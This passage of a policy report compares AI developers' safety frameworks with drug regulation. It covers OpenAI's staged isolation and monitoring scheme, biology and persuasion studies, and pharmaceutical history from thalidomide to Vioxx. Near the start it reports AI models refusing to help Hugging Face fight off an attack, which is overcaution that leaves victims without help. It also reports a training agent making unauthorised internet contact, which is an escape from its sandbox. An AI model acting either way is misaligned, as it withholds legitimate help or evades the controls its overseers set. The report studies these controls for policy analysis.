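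It is impossible to say whether OpenAI caught a harm in advance here, because nobody has shown what Astra would have done with weaker safeguards. The burden on OpenAI is easier to see. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it watches. OpenAI also paused one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

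Safeguards meant to stop hackers can also hinder legitimate users, including the victims of an attack. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to fight off the July attack, but the models refused to help, so it turned to an open Chinese model.

The Critical rating also came sooner than OpenAI had planned for. In April 2025 it said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached that level. It had not done so when it rated Astra, so it had to apply rules it already considered out of date.

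On 18 August OpenAI told reporters that it was changing its Preparedness Framework. Axios called this a rewrite in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, while OpenAI said only that it would "evolve" the framework. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI said developers should have to present evidence of safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. It was still working on a framework to make this standard practice. By early December it had apparently not published a new version of the Preparedness Framework.

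The fullest description of the new approach so far is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), sets out its three stages:

- In research, models run without a live internet connection and OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring.
- In internal deployment, staff use a model for real work, so it can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. OpenAI relies more on the model's training and on filters, and still monitors all of its use.
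- In external deployment, the public gets access, and OpenAI adds outside testing for its most capable models and investigations of suspicious accounts.

A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI is thus paying more attention to where a model is and what it can reach, in addition to what it can do. This resembles Annex III's classification by use, and it directly addresses the gap in July, when a test's safeguards depended on how capable OpenAI thought the model was.

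On 20 September, soon after the new monitoring began, an agent in a training run found a way to make limited contact with the internet. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, people began investigating three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours. In July, OpenAI had taken about nine days after the first break-in at Hugging Face to discover that its models were behind it.

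The comparison isn't exact, since the September agent did much less. Two and a half hours is also well over the 30 minutes OpenAI had set in August for pausing work after its most severe alerts, if this counted as one. But the September case is some of the best evidence in the record that a safeguard can stop an event from growing. OpenAI kept its most capable models out of training and evaluation until 1 October while it fixed the fault.

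### Do EU rules cover a model still in testing?

According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The Commission faces a difficulty because the AI Act mainly regulates models that a company has put on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the duties in Article 55, including reducing systemic risks and keeping a model secure, begin when the model is put on the market.

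In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described the main model in the breach as a research prototype that it had never intended to release. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that, because of this exemption, the Act does not cover the July tests, The Next Web reported in October.

The Commission could answer in several ways. One is to argue that the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and that Hugging Face's servers were real. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the law defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had intended to keep its models inside a laboratory.

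The second answer relies on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that also took part and copied some private data from Hugging Face. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU in July, the exemption for models not yet on the market would not apply. OpenAI could reply that Sol played a minor part and that the version under test had different safeguards from the one it sold.

The Commission could also treat the prototype and a product on the market as one model if both came from the same large training run. In its July 2025 guidelines, it said that a model's life begins with its first large training run, and that later versions the same developer builds from that run belong to the same model. OpenAI has said only that the prototype was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

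OpenAI's May 2026 document on legal compliance gives the Commission some support. In it, OpenAI says its risk process covers released models and, "in some cases", internal models that might get round human oversight. But OpenAI may be going further than the law requires, so this does not prove that the law applies.

The law's plain wording seems to favor the companies if a model was never going to be sold. That would leave a large gap in the law, because the tests meant to reveal a dangerous ability would be exempt from the duties that the ability triggers. Timing may also matter, because the Commission gained its power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, after the breach.

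### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* named no algorithms and gave no methods. The companies had told the US government before the announcement. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record.

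Neither company had published a threshold that clearly named this ability. OpenAI's cyber levels concern flaws in software and attacks on computer systems. A software flaw is a mistake in a particular program that its maker can usually correct. A weakness in a cryptographic method can affect every program that uses it, even if the programmers made no mistakes, and replacing the method everywhere may take years.

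Someone could stretch the Critical level to cover the case, because it includes "novel strategies for cyberattacks" on well-protected targets. But OpenAI's definition requires the model to both devise and carry out the strategy. A model that only writes a mathematical proof doesn't carry out an attack, even if the proof might help someone else read millions of private messages. OpenAI's tests might not detect this ability either, because testing a model on a set of browser flaws measures a different skill.

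Anthropic's threshold for greatly accelerated research is closer in purpose, since sudden progress in code-breaking could upset international security. But Anthropic did not name code-breaking, and producing one important result is far from automating the field.

The companies seem to have handled the discovery carefully even though no category named it. They found it through fairly open-ended testing, and their staff recognised what it meant. This supports looking for dangers beyond a fixed list, a practice that Stelling and colleagues found to be the weakest part of company frameworks. It would be unwise to count on the same luck at a developer with fewer cryptographers or less contact with a government. No harm had come to light by the time of the announcement, so the case is still a hazard and does not yet belong among the four outcomes.

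### Biological weapons

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with stronger safeguards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It added them because it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model had crossed its threshold for requiring them, although it had not concluded that the model had done so. The safeguards included real-time filters on requests and replies, and tighter security against theft of the model.

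One of the tests behind the decision gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. This improvement of about two and a half times was below the fivefold improvement that Anthropic associated with significant extra risk, but it was still high enough to be concerning. The test also scored only written plans, which would be much harder to carry out than to write.

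*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, describes a randomised trial of 153 novices in a physical laboratory. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. They spent eight weeks on harmless tasks that together resembled the work of building a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

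These percentages represent four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a large effect. Researchers would need more than 300 people in each group to reliably detect a doubling from 6.6%. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest handicap) to 2.62 (a substantial advantage).

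Tests at a desk have found much bigger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, also from early 2026, found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The two studies are compatible if AI explains biology well but cannot yet supply much of the practical skill needed in a laboratory. Both used older models than those on sale in December 2026, so neither settles how much AI could help a novice now.

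Nobody has publicly tied a mass-casualty biological attack to help from AI. But successful biological attacks by individuals or small groups were already rare before chatbots existed, so the 18 months since Anthropic's decision are too short for the lack of a known case to prove much.

An attack would not necessarily mean that Anthropic's safeguards had failed, because they cover only its own models and an attacker could download an open model that has none. If no attack happens, Anthropic's filters may not be the reason. It is therefore still unclear whether Anthropic caught a real harm in advance or responded to a false alarm.

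The case for acting anyway is that the possible loss is large and filters on a narrow range of topics are a fairly small burden. This is reasonable, but it depends on a judgement about how likely that loss is, which no list of incidents has confirmed or refuted.

### Mass persuasion

OpenAI set a threshold for persuasion but later dropped it. Its December 2023 framework treated persuasion as one of four dangerous abilities, and in 2024 it rated both GPT-4o and o1 as Medium. o1 did better than roughly 80% to 90% of human writers on arguments from a Reddit debating forum. Under its rules then, OpenAI would not release a model that remained above Medium after safeguards.

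In April 2025 OpenAI removed the persuasion category. Its main reasons were that persuasion did not fit its new definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions across society, such as labels showing where a video or image came from. OpenAI kept its bans on using its products for political campaigning and continued to investigate covert propaganda.

In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions to the change. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, said it ignored context, because persuasion could be especially dangerous to children or to people under authoritarian governments. A safety researcher outside OpenAI defended the change, arguing that persuasion is hard to test before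 release and much vaguer than help with a chemical weapon.

Two experiments from 2026 offer evidence on who was right. In June, Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford published *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. The AI they tested was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations, so it changed what people did with their money as well as what they said in a survey.

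Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested slower, hidden influence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). In their experiment with 3,160 participants, a chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

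| | Who or what the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | AI against debate champions | AI more persuasive |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | AI against professional canvassers | Nearly three times as effective at raising donations |
| Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | 1 point |
| Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla | One openly persuasive conversation | 21 points |

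The results are more consistent than they first appear. AI argues extremely well when someone wants an argument, but most people don't use a chatbot to have their views on economic policy challenged. Covert persuasion can reach people who don't want an argument, but the argument it makes is much weaker. The subject may also have come up too rarely over eight weeks to have much effect.

AI models therefore now have the persuasive ability that OpenAI once tracked. A model that beats debate champions could well have reached High under the 2023 framework, which would have required OpenAI to reduce the risk before release. The feared harm, a campaign that changes an election, is still unproven. A one-point shift could decide a close vote, but Velez and colleagues measured views on only one policy, and voters in a real campaign also hear from the other side.

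A general capability threshold might also work poorly here. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), an earlier study of nearly 77,000 people and 19 models, found that special training could make a model up to 51% more persuasive, and a change of instructions up to 27%. Both usually mattered more than making the model larger. A developer that tested only the standard version could miss how persuasive a campaign might make the model by modifying it.

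European rules have since partly restored the category. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI signed, lists harmful manipulation among the main systemic risks. OpenAI included it in its May 2026 compliance document, but called its approach "exploratory" and set no levels like those for hacking and weapons. It prefers to monitor for influence campaigns after release. This monitoring can expose a customer who runs hundreds of fake accounts, but it offers much less protection when the company operating a chatbot tells it to argue a political case.

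## Did safety testing or reported injuries reveal the dangers of new medicines?

Medicines have a much longer record than AI, and their regulators use both safety testing and injury reports for every product. Before a new drug goes on sale, its maker tests it on cells and animals, then on a few volunteers, and finally on hundreds or thousands of patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally expects at least two well-controlled trials, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. This testing is forward-looking because a company has to show that its drug is safe even if the drug has never hurt anyone.

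The backward-looking half begins after approval. Doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects, and regulators respond with warnings, further studies or, occasionally, a withdrawal.

### The elixir that led to safety testing

In 1937 American law did not require safety tests for new medicines. That June a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company reported that customers wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, which doctors already used safely as tablets and powder against streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, then shipped it across the country (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). The mixture caused kidney failure and killed more than 100 people, many of them children with sore throats.

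A few simple animal tests would have shown that Massengill's elixir was lethal, and medical journals had already reported that its solvent, diethylene glycol, could damage the kidneys. The FDA could seize the stock only because the name "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", selling it would have been legal. Inspectors recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons, and those six caused all the deaths.

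A bill to reform the drug laws had stalled in Congress until the diethylene glycol deaths revived it. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. Congress was responding to recorded harm, but the Act covered every new drug, including those that had not hurt anyone. Most bans on recreational drugs, by contrast, began as lists of known substances. A law based strictly on the incident would have banned diethylene glycol in medicines without covering other poisons.

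### Why the United States largely escaped thalidomide

In September 1960 the American company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that had been on the market in Europe since about 1957. Under the 1938 Act, a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had started there the month before. In an oral history published by the FDA, she recalled that her supervisors expected the application, for a sleeping pill, to be "a very easy one".

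Kelsey and her colleagues had several reasons to hold it back:

- Many of the roughly 30 doctors' reports were "more testimonials than scientific studies".
- Animals tolerated large doses, but they absorbed the drug poorly, so their good health proved little.
- A letter in the *British Medical Journal* of 31 December 1960 described painful nerve damage in patients who had taken thalidomide for some time.
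- Merrell had studied its use only in late pregnancy.

Kelsey worried that if a few months of thalidomide could damage an adult's nerves, the drug might also harm a fetus exposed for up to nine months. FDA doctors were already concerned about such effects, because an antibiotic was particularly toxic to small babies and hormones given to prevent miscarriage had partly masculinised some baby girls. Kelsey did not expect babies to be born with missing arms and legs. She later said her objections were "really on theoretical grounds", since nobody had shown that the drug was safe.

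FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey was still asking for evidence that thalidomide was safe when Merrell told the agency, on 30 November 1961, that the German manufacturer was withdrawing the drug. Vargesson (2015) reports in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* that companies had distributed it in 46 countries and that it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. The FDA found about 17 affected children in the United States, and in about half of those cases the mother had got the drug abroad.

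This is very close to a case of harm caught in advance, although no rule had mentioned birth defects. Because the Act made Merrell responsible for showing that thalidomide was safe, Kelsey only had to notice that the evidence was missing and did not have to predict what the drug would do.

But the duty to test might not have been enough by itself. Merrell had offered to print a warning that nobody knew whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, and a better application could well have won approval with that warning. More animal tests might not have helped either, because mice, the usual test animals, are less sensitive to thalidomide than rabbits or monkeys. The forward-looking rule allowed Kelsey to hold the drug back for 14 months with her questions. By then, doctors in Germany and Australia had linked it to the deformities, so the proof of danger came from children injured in other countries.

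The 1938 Act also let companies test drugs on people without first showing the FDA any safety data. Merrell had sent thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors and told some of them not to bother much with records. Many of the doctors' patients did not know the drug was experimental.

Congress had been arguing about drug reform for five or six years when the press reported how narrowly the country had escaped the disaster abroad. It then passed the 1962 amendments unanimously. As with the EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes, a scandal broke while lawmakers already had a suitable bill in front of them. The reforms strengthened both safety testing and the reporting of injuries. Drugs no longer gained approval by default, and patients in trials had to give consent. According to the FDA, companies had to keep records of side effects and report them promptly. New regulations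 in 1963 required companies to submit safety data before the first human trial.

### How often animals reveal what a drug does to people

*Concordance of the Toxicity of Pharmaceuticals in Humans and in Animals* (Olson, Betton and colleagues, 2000) used data from 12 drug companies to examine how well animal tests predict harm to people. The companies listed drugs that, in human trials, had caused harm serious enough to end development, limit the dose, require monitoring or restrict who could take the drug. Their toxicologists then checked whether animals had shown damage to the same organ.

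The survey covered 150 drugs and 221 kinds of harm. Tests in at least one animal species had predicted the harm in 71% of cases. Rodent tests had predicted it in 43% of cases, and tests in other animals, mainly dogs, in 63%. Animal tests had predicted 91% of harms to the blood and 85% of harms to the gut, but only 5 of 14 skin reactions.

The survey left out drugs that looked too toxic in animals to be tried in people, which were the tests' clearest successes, so the 71% is not the share of dangerous drugs that animal tests stop. It also left out false alarms, where a drug harmed animals but would not have harmed people, so a test that flagged every drug as dangerous to every organ would have scored 100%.

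Later studies used other designs. *Animal to human translation*, a 2019 review, describes a Japanese study by Tamaki and colleagues of drugs approved between 2001 and 2010. The largest study so far is *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans* (2026), by Liu and Fan, two Johnson & Johnson researchers. Liu and Fan also summarise a study by an industry group, the IQ Consortium, that did count false alarms.

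| Study | Drugs | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues | 150 | Animals had given a warning for 71% of human harms |
| Tamaki and colleagues | 142 | Animal data could predict 48% of side effects |
| IQ Consortium | 182 | Harm appeared in people in 43% of cases with an animal warning and 14% without one |
| Liu and Fan | 7,565 | Many warnings were informative, but clean results rarely were |

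Liu and Fan relied mainly on likelihood ratios. The ratio for an animal warning is how many times more common the warning is among drugs that cause the same harm in people than among drugs that don't. For neutropenia, a shortage of white blood cells, it was 16.1 for conventional small-molecule drugs. If one drug in ten causes neutropenia, the odds are 1 to 9, and an animal warning raises them to 16.1 to 9, a probability of 64%. For the vague finding "hepatotoxicity" (liver damage), the ratio was only 2.2, which would raise a 10% probability to about 20%.

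An animal test that finds no toxicity is less useful than one that does. For most side effects, a negative result reduced the odds of harm by a factor of less than three. If the factor is two, odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 18, and the probability falls only from 10% to about 5%. *Recent efforts to elucidate the scientific validity of animal-based drug tests*, a critique of animal testing, reaches the same conclusion and points out that drugs go on to human trials because they showed no toxicity in animals, which is the result that predicts least. The criticism is fair, though even a crude animal test would have kept the 1937 elixir off the market.

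### The first dose of TGN1412

On 13 March 2006, researchers in London gave six healthy young men TGN1412, an experimental antibody for leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. Within minutes, the men's immune cells began releasing large amounts of cytokines, the proteins they use to signal to one another. *Living in LALA land?* reports that the reaction was life-threatening and left some volunteers with permanent injuries.

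The researchers had followed the usual method of finding the highest dose that did not harm animals and starting people on a small fraction of it, in this case one five-hundredth of the dose that monkeys had tolerated. *TGN1412* suggests that people may have reacted so much more strongly because of a subtle difference between the human and monkey versions of the antibody's target.

TGN1412's developers had chosen it for its unusual power to activate immune cells. Scientists knew that this kind of molecule could trigger the release of cytokines, and the monkeys had released small amounts of them. A threat model based on how the drug worked could have identified the danger, which the standard calculation barely took into account.

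An expert group led by Sir Gordon Duff investigated, and its recommendations greatly changed how researchers run first trials in people. In 2007 the European Medicines Agency advised developers of high-risk drugs to use tests on human cells as well as animals to estimate the smallest dose likely to have *any* effect in people, and to start with that dose if it was lower than the one given by the traditional method. The agency also recommended treating one volunteer first and waiting before treating the next, which researchers had not done in the London trial.

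The test itself caused harm, as OpenAI's hacking tests did in July 2026. It also partly worked, because it exposed the danger after six people had taken the drug rather than thousands.

### What appears only after approval

Even large trials miss rare harms. KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals* cites earlier Yale research that found most of the main trials behind US approvals had fewer than 1,000 patients and lasted six months or less. By the 3/*n* rule for clean records, if 1,000 people took a drug in a trial and none had liver failure, the drug could still cause up to about 3,000 cases among its first million users.

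In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), the same Yale team, Downing, Shah and colleagues, followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 to measure how often new dangers appeared after approval. They counted withdrawals, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) and public safety announcements. By February 2017, 71 of the drugs (32%) had had at least one such event. The first came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

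Only three of the 222 drugs left the market for safety reasons: the painkiller Bextra, the bowel drug Zelnorm and the psoriasis drug Raptiva. So nearly a third had a danger that trials had missed or underestimated, but the danger seldom outweighed the benefits. The study counted only dangers that the FDA had noticed and acted on, so the true share may be higher.

Weaker evidence at approval seems to matter more for later safety problems than a quick review does. Drugs that the FDA approved early, usually on indirect evidence such as tumour size, had about twice the rate of later safety events. Drugs that it reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate, perhaps because their evidence was unusually clear. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2026) found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs with early approval later had a safety action,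 after a median of 2.2 years. Most of these actions were ordinary label warnings, which Downing and colleagues did not count. Six drugs received new boxed warnings, and two of the actions were withdrawals.

Serious warnings often follow milder ones. *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* found that specific new boxed warnings appeared on antibody drugs at a rate of 3.4% a year, while those with no earlier label warning about the same danger appeared at only 0.9% a year. Surveillance therefore lets regulators act in stages if they respond to the early signs.

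### Why Vioxx stayed on sale for five years

In May 1999, Merck began selling rofecoxib (Vioxx), a painkiller designed to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs. A year later, Merck had the results of VIGOR, a trial comparing rofecoxib with the older painkiller naproxen in 8,076 patients with arthritis. Rofecoxib roughly halved the number of serious stomach and gut problems, but 0.5% of patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018, *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*). If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly 20 people compared with 4.

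VIGOR had no placebo group, so the difference in heart attacks could mean that rofecoxib caused them or that naproxen prevented them. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* explains that the trial's investigators favoured the second explanation. This was generous to rofecoxib, because naproxen would have had to prevent about four in five heart attacks to account for the whole difference, far more than aspirin does.

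The FDA received the results in June 2000. Rofecoxib's label gained a warning about heart attacks and strokes in April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after patients taking it in a trial had nearly twice the rate of cardiovascular events as those taking a placebo. By then more than 80 million people had used it.

Estimates of the harm vary widely. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* cites an estimate by the FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues of up to 120,000 cardiovascular events in the United States, 40,000 to 60,000 of them fatal. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, suggest there may have been 1.3 million extra events worldwide. They applied the placebo trial's rate of 16 extra events per 1,000 patients to all 80 million users. That figure is probably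 much too high, because people in the trial took the drug for long periods and many other users did not. In one of their analyses, the risk rose clearly only after three months of continuous use.

Doctors' reports were a poor way to discover this harm, because an older patient who has a heart attack while taking a painkiller looks just like the many who have heart attacks anyway. The invented figures below are for two drugs, one that causes a rare birth defect and one that makes heart attacks 20% more common.

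| | Rare birth defect | Heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cases expected without the drug | 1 | 1,000 |
| Extra cases the drug causes | 20 | 200 |
| Chance that the drug caused a given case | 95% | 17% |

The second drug injures ten times as many people, but a doctor who sees one of its victims has little reason to suspect the drug. Moslemzadeh and colleagues add that doctors and patients fail to report more than 90% of serious drug reactions.

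Medical records can reveal such a pattern even if no one suspects the drug in any particular case. Moslemzadeh and colleagues used British records to compare 3,218 rofecoxib users who later had a first heart attack, stroke or diagnosis of heart failure with similar users who had not. They found that current use raised the risk by 18%. They also did a case-crossover study, which compared each patient's use of the drug just before the event with the same patient's use at earlier times. This removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as inherited risk. It showed an 83% increase in risk, and the association would have been detectable two years after the drug's British launch.

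These researchers already knew which drug and which illnesses to examine. A regulator in 2001 would have had to search thousands of combinations of drugs and illnesses, and some would have looked alarming by chance. The case-crossover method also exaggerates the risk when a drug's use is growing, as it often is after launch. So two years is an optimistic estimate of how soon a regulator could have found the problem.

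Even that would have come in May 2001, almost a year after the FDA received the VIGOR results. A randomised trial had given the first strong warning, and most of the delay came afterwards, while Merck and the FDA decided what it meant. Better surveillance might have settled that question sooner, but it would not have forced anyone to act.

### From terfenadine to a routine heart test

Terfenadine, sold as Seldane in the United States, was one of the first hay fever drugs that did not make people sleepy. It went on sale in the 1980s, and for years nobody recognised that it could disturb the heart. Five steps led from the first known case to a worldwide test.

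In autumn 1989, doctors at a naval hospital in Bethesda, Maryland, described a patient with torsades de pointes, a heart rhythm that can cause sudden death, who was taking the allergy pill terfenadine. According to *QTc prolongation assessment in anticancer drug development*, doctors knew this rhythm mainly as a side effect of certain heart drugs. They did not expect it from an allergy pill.

After each beat, heart cells must recharge before they can beat again. They do this partly by letting potassium out through a channel called hERG. Terfenadine blocks that channel, which delays recharging and lengthens the *QT interval*, a stretch of the heartbeat that doctors can measure on an electrocardiogram (ECG). A long QT interval can lead to torsades.

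Terfenadine's danger may have been discovered late because most people's bodies convert nearly all of the drug into a harmless substance before it can reach the heart. But certain antifungal drugs, antibiotics and grapefruit juice block the enzyme that converts it, so terfenadine builds up. *Beyond Body Weight* notes that animals and people both break the drug down efficiently when they take it alone, and that no routine laboratory test for this effect existed. Cardiologists had checked ECGs during the drug's development, but Pater (2005) notes in *Methodological considerations in the design of trials for safety assessment* that they missed the change, apparently because they measured the tracings by eye.

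Terfenadine's harmless breakdown product, fexofenadine, relieved allergies without blocking the channel. Once fexofenadine was available as a replacement, the FDA asked terfenadine's manufacturer to withdraw the drug. By then, doctors had linked terfenadine to 41 cases of torsades, one of them fatal (McMillan, Gavaghan and Mirams, 2017, *Early afterdepolarisation tendency as a simulated pro-arrhythmic risk indicator*). The true number was probably higher, because doctors report few of the side effects that occur.

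In 1997, European regulators published a first document on drugs that lengthen the QT interval. In May 2005, an international body of regulators and drug companies agreed on a guideline called E14, which led to ECG studies of nearly all new small-molecule drugs that enter the bloodstream. In the standard version, volunteers take the new drug, a placebo and a drug known to lengthen the QT interval slightly, which researchers use to confirm that their measurements can detect a small effect. A normal QT interval lasts about 400 milliseconds, and the result counts as negative if researchers can be confident that the new drug adds less than 10 milliseconds.

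Almost 16 years passed between the Bethesda case and E14. But the test now applies to drugs that have never hurt anyone, including drugs for other illnesses. Regulators had worked out a general cause from a few incidents and could then look for it before a drug caused injuries.

The cheaper laboratory and animal tests done before the human study have a mixed record. *The Challenges of Predicting Drug-Induced QTc Prolongation in Humans* examined 150 drugs that had rigorous QT studies in people. Of the 43 that lengthened the QT interval, the earlier tests had failed to predict 28. The tests probably detect a larger share of such drugs than this, because companies often abandon drugs with bad early results, and those drugs are left out of the comparison.

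False alarms are harder to count. A longer QT interval is a warning sign rather than an injury, and some drugs that block hERG seldom cause torsades. Verapamil, a widely used heart drug, blocks the channel but also reduces the flow of calcium into heart cells, which largely cancels the danger. A company that discovered verapamil today and looked only at its hERG result might well drop it. *Update on ICH E14/S7B Cardiac Safety Regulations* stresses that the main purpose of E14 was to show which drugs needed closer ECG monitoring in later trials, not to settle whether they cause torsades. Companies with several candidate drugs nevertheless have good reason to discard any that block hERG.

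Some useful medicines have therefore almost certainly been lost, but nobody has a reliable number because an abandoned drug never goes through the large trial that would show it was safe. Since 2022, regulators have reduced the burden a little by allowing clean results from the hERG test and an animal study, together with ECGs from early human trials, to replace the dedicated QT study in some cases.

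### Where AI differs from a pill

Every packet of terfenadine contained the same molecule, so a case in Maryland was evidence about the drug everywhere. But a developer can change a chatbot overnight, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with an update that made ChatGPT overly flattering, and evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one.

Drug researchers can also control who takes a medicine. Olson and colleagues chose medicines for their study partly because researchers measure people's exposure to them accurately. Researchers could run a similar trial for some AI harms, such as the effects of a companion app on lonely adults, but they cannot randomly assign criminals to use a hacking model on real hospitals. Unlike diseases and drug interactions, criminals also look for ways around safeguards.

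The third difference is that medical records let researchers calculate a drug's rate of harm. British doctors' files, for example, show who received rofecoxib (Vioxx) and who later had a heart attack. AI developers can count their users and often read their conversations, but they seldom learn which users later went to hospital, and hospitals seldom record which chatbot a patient used. Until someone can link this information, if a chatbot made a common illness slightly more common, the harm could go unnoticed for longer than the harm from Vioxx did.

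## Do drug bans work better as lists of known substances or as general definitions?

Drug-control authorities constantly face suppliers who redesign molecules to escape bans, a problem medicines regulators rarely have. A government can ban drugs by name, usually after they have hurt people, or write a general definition that covers drugs nobody has made yet. General definitions seem to have reduced the number of new drugs in some of the families they cover and helped close shops that sold such drugs openly. But suppliers moved to other families or other ways of selling, and there is little good evidence that the definitions have reduced the overall harm from drugs.

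### A ban that three atoms could avoid

In the 1950s the Swiss company CIBA developed a group of painkillers now called nitazenes. The strongest, etonitazene, was about 1,000 times as potent as morphine in animals, and the risk of overdose was too great for it to become a medicine. Governments placed etonitazene and a close relative under international control in 1961, according to *Collaborative harm reduction efforts lead to the first detection of 5-cyano isotodesnitazene*. The decision was forward-looking, because few people outside research had heard of nitazenes, but it covered only those two substances, by name.

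Isotonitazene reached illegal markets in Europe and North America in 2019. It differs from etonitazene only by one extra carbon atom and two extra hydrogen atoms in a side chain, so the 1961 listing of etonitazene did not apply to it. Laboratories have recently reported about 30 nitazenes to the United Nations' early-warning service.

A list of banned drugs has the great advantage that anyone can check whether a substance is on it, but adding each new name takes time. HHC, a chemically altered cannabis compound, appeared in Europe in 2022 as a legal alternative to cannabis and came under international control only in December 2025. According to the European Union Drugs Agency's yearly survey, *European Drug Report 2026* (2026), sellers now offer close relatives such as HHC acetate instead.

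### How similar is "substantially similar"?

In 1986 the US Congress tried to close this gap with the Analogue Act, which applies only to drugs meant for human consumption. Under the Act, courts treat an unlisted drug like one on the strictest list if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a seriously restricted drug. Prosecutors generally also have to show that its effect on the nervous system is substantially similar or stronger, or that the seller claimed or intended it to be.

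Congress didn't say how to measure similarity. In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado ruled that the Act was too vague to apply to the drug alpha-ethyltryptamine, after chemists disagreed about whether its structure was close enough to that of listed drugs. The government banned the drug by name the following year.

The best-known challenge came from Stephen McFadden, who supplied a video shop in Charlottesville, Virginia, with "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine. He labelled some packets "not for human consumption" and others as containing no analogues of certain banned drugs. He had borrowed this language from the Act, but he argued at trial that he had not known the law covered his products.

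In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must prove either that the seller knew the drug was controlled or that he knew which drug he was selling, including the features that made it an analogue. McFadden had argued that a looser knowledge requirement could make the Analogue Act unconstitutionally vague. The Court replied that the Act was unambiguous about the knowledge it required, and that requiring knowledge reduces vagueness anyway.

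The ruling protects people who don't know what they are selling, but it doesn't tell a chemist how closely a legal substance can resemble a banned one. NACDL's *McFadden v. United States* (2015), a brief from an association of defence lawyers, complained that courts used markedly different tests for similarity and that scientists had no agreed test. The association was not neutral, but the Colorado case supports its complaint.

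### Banning a whole chemical family

A structural definition avoids much of this argument by describing which parts of a molecule may vary and how. Britain used one in 1977 to ban a large family of stimulants and hallucinogens, including MDMA, or ecstasy. MDMA had been illegal for about ten years when it became popular there in the late 1980s, but the ban did not prevent hundreds of thousands of people from taking it.

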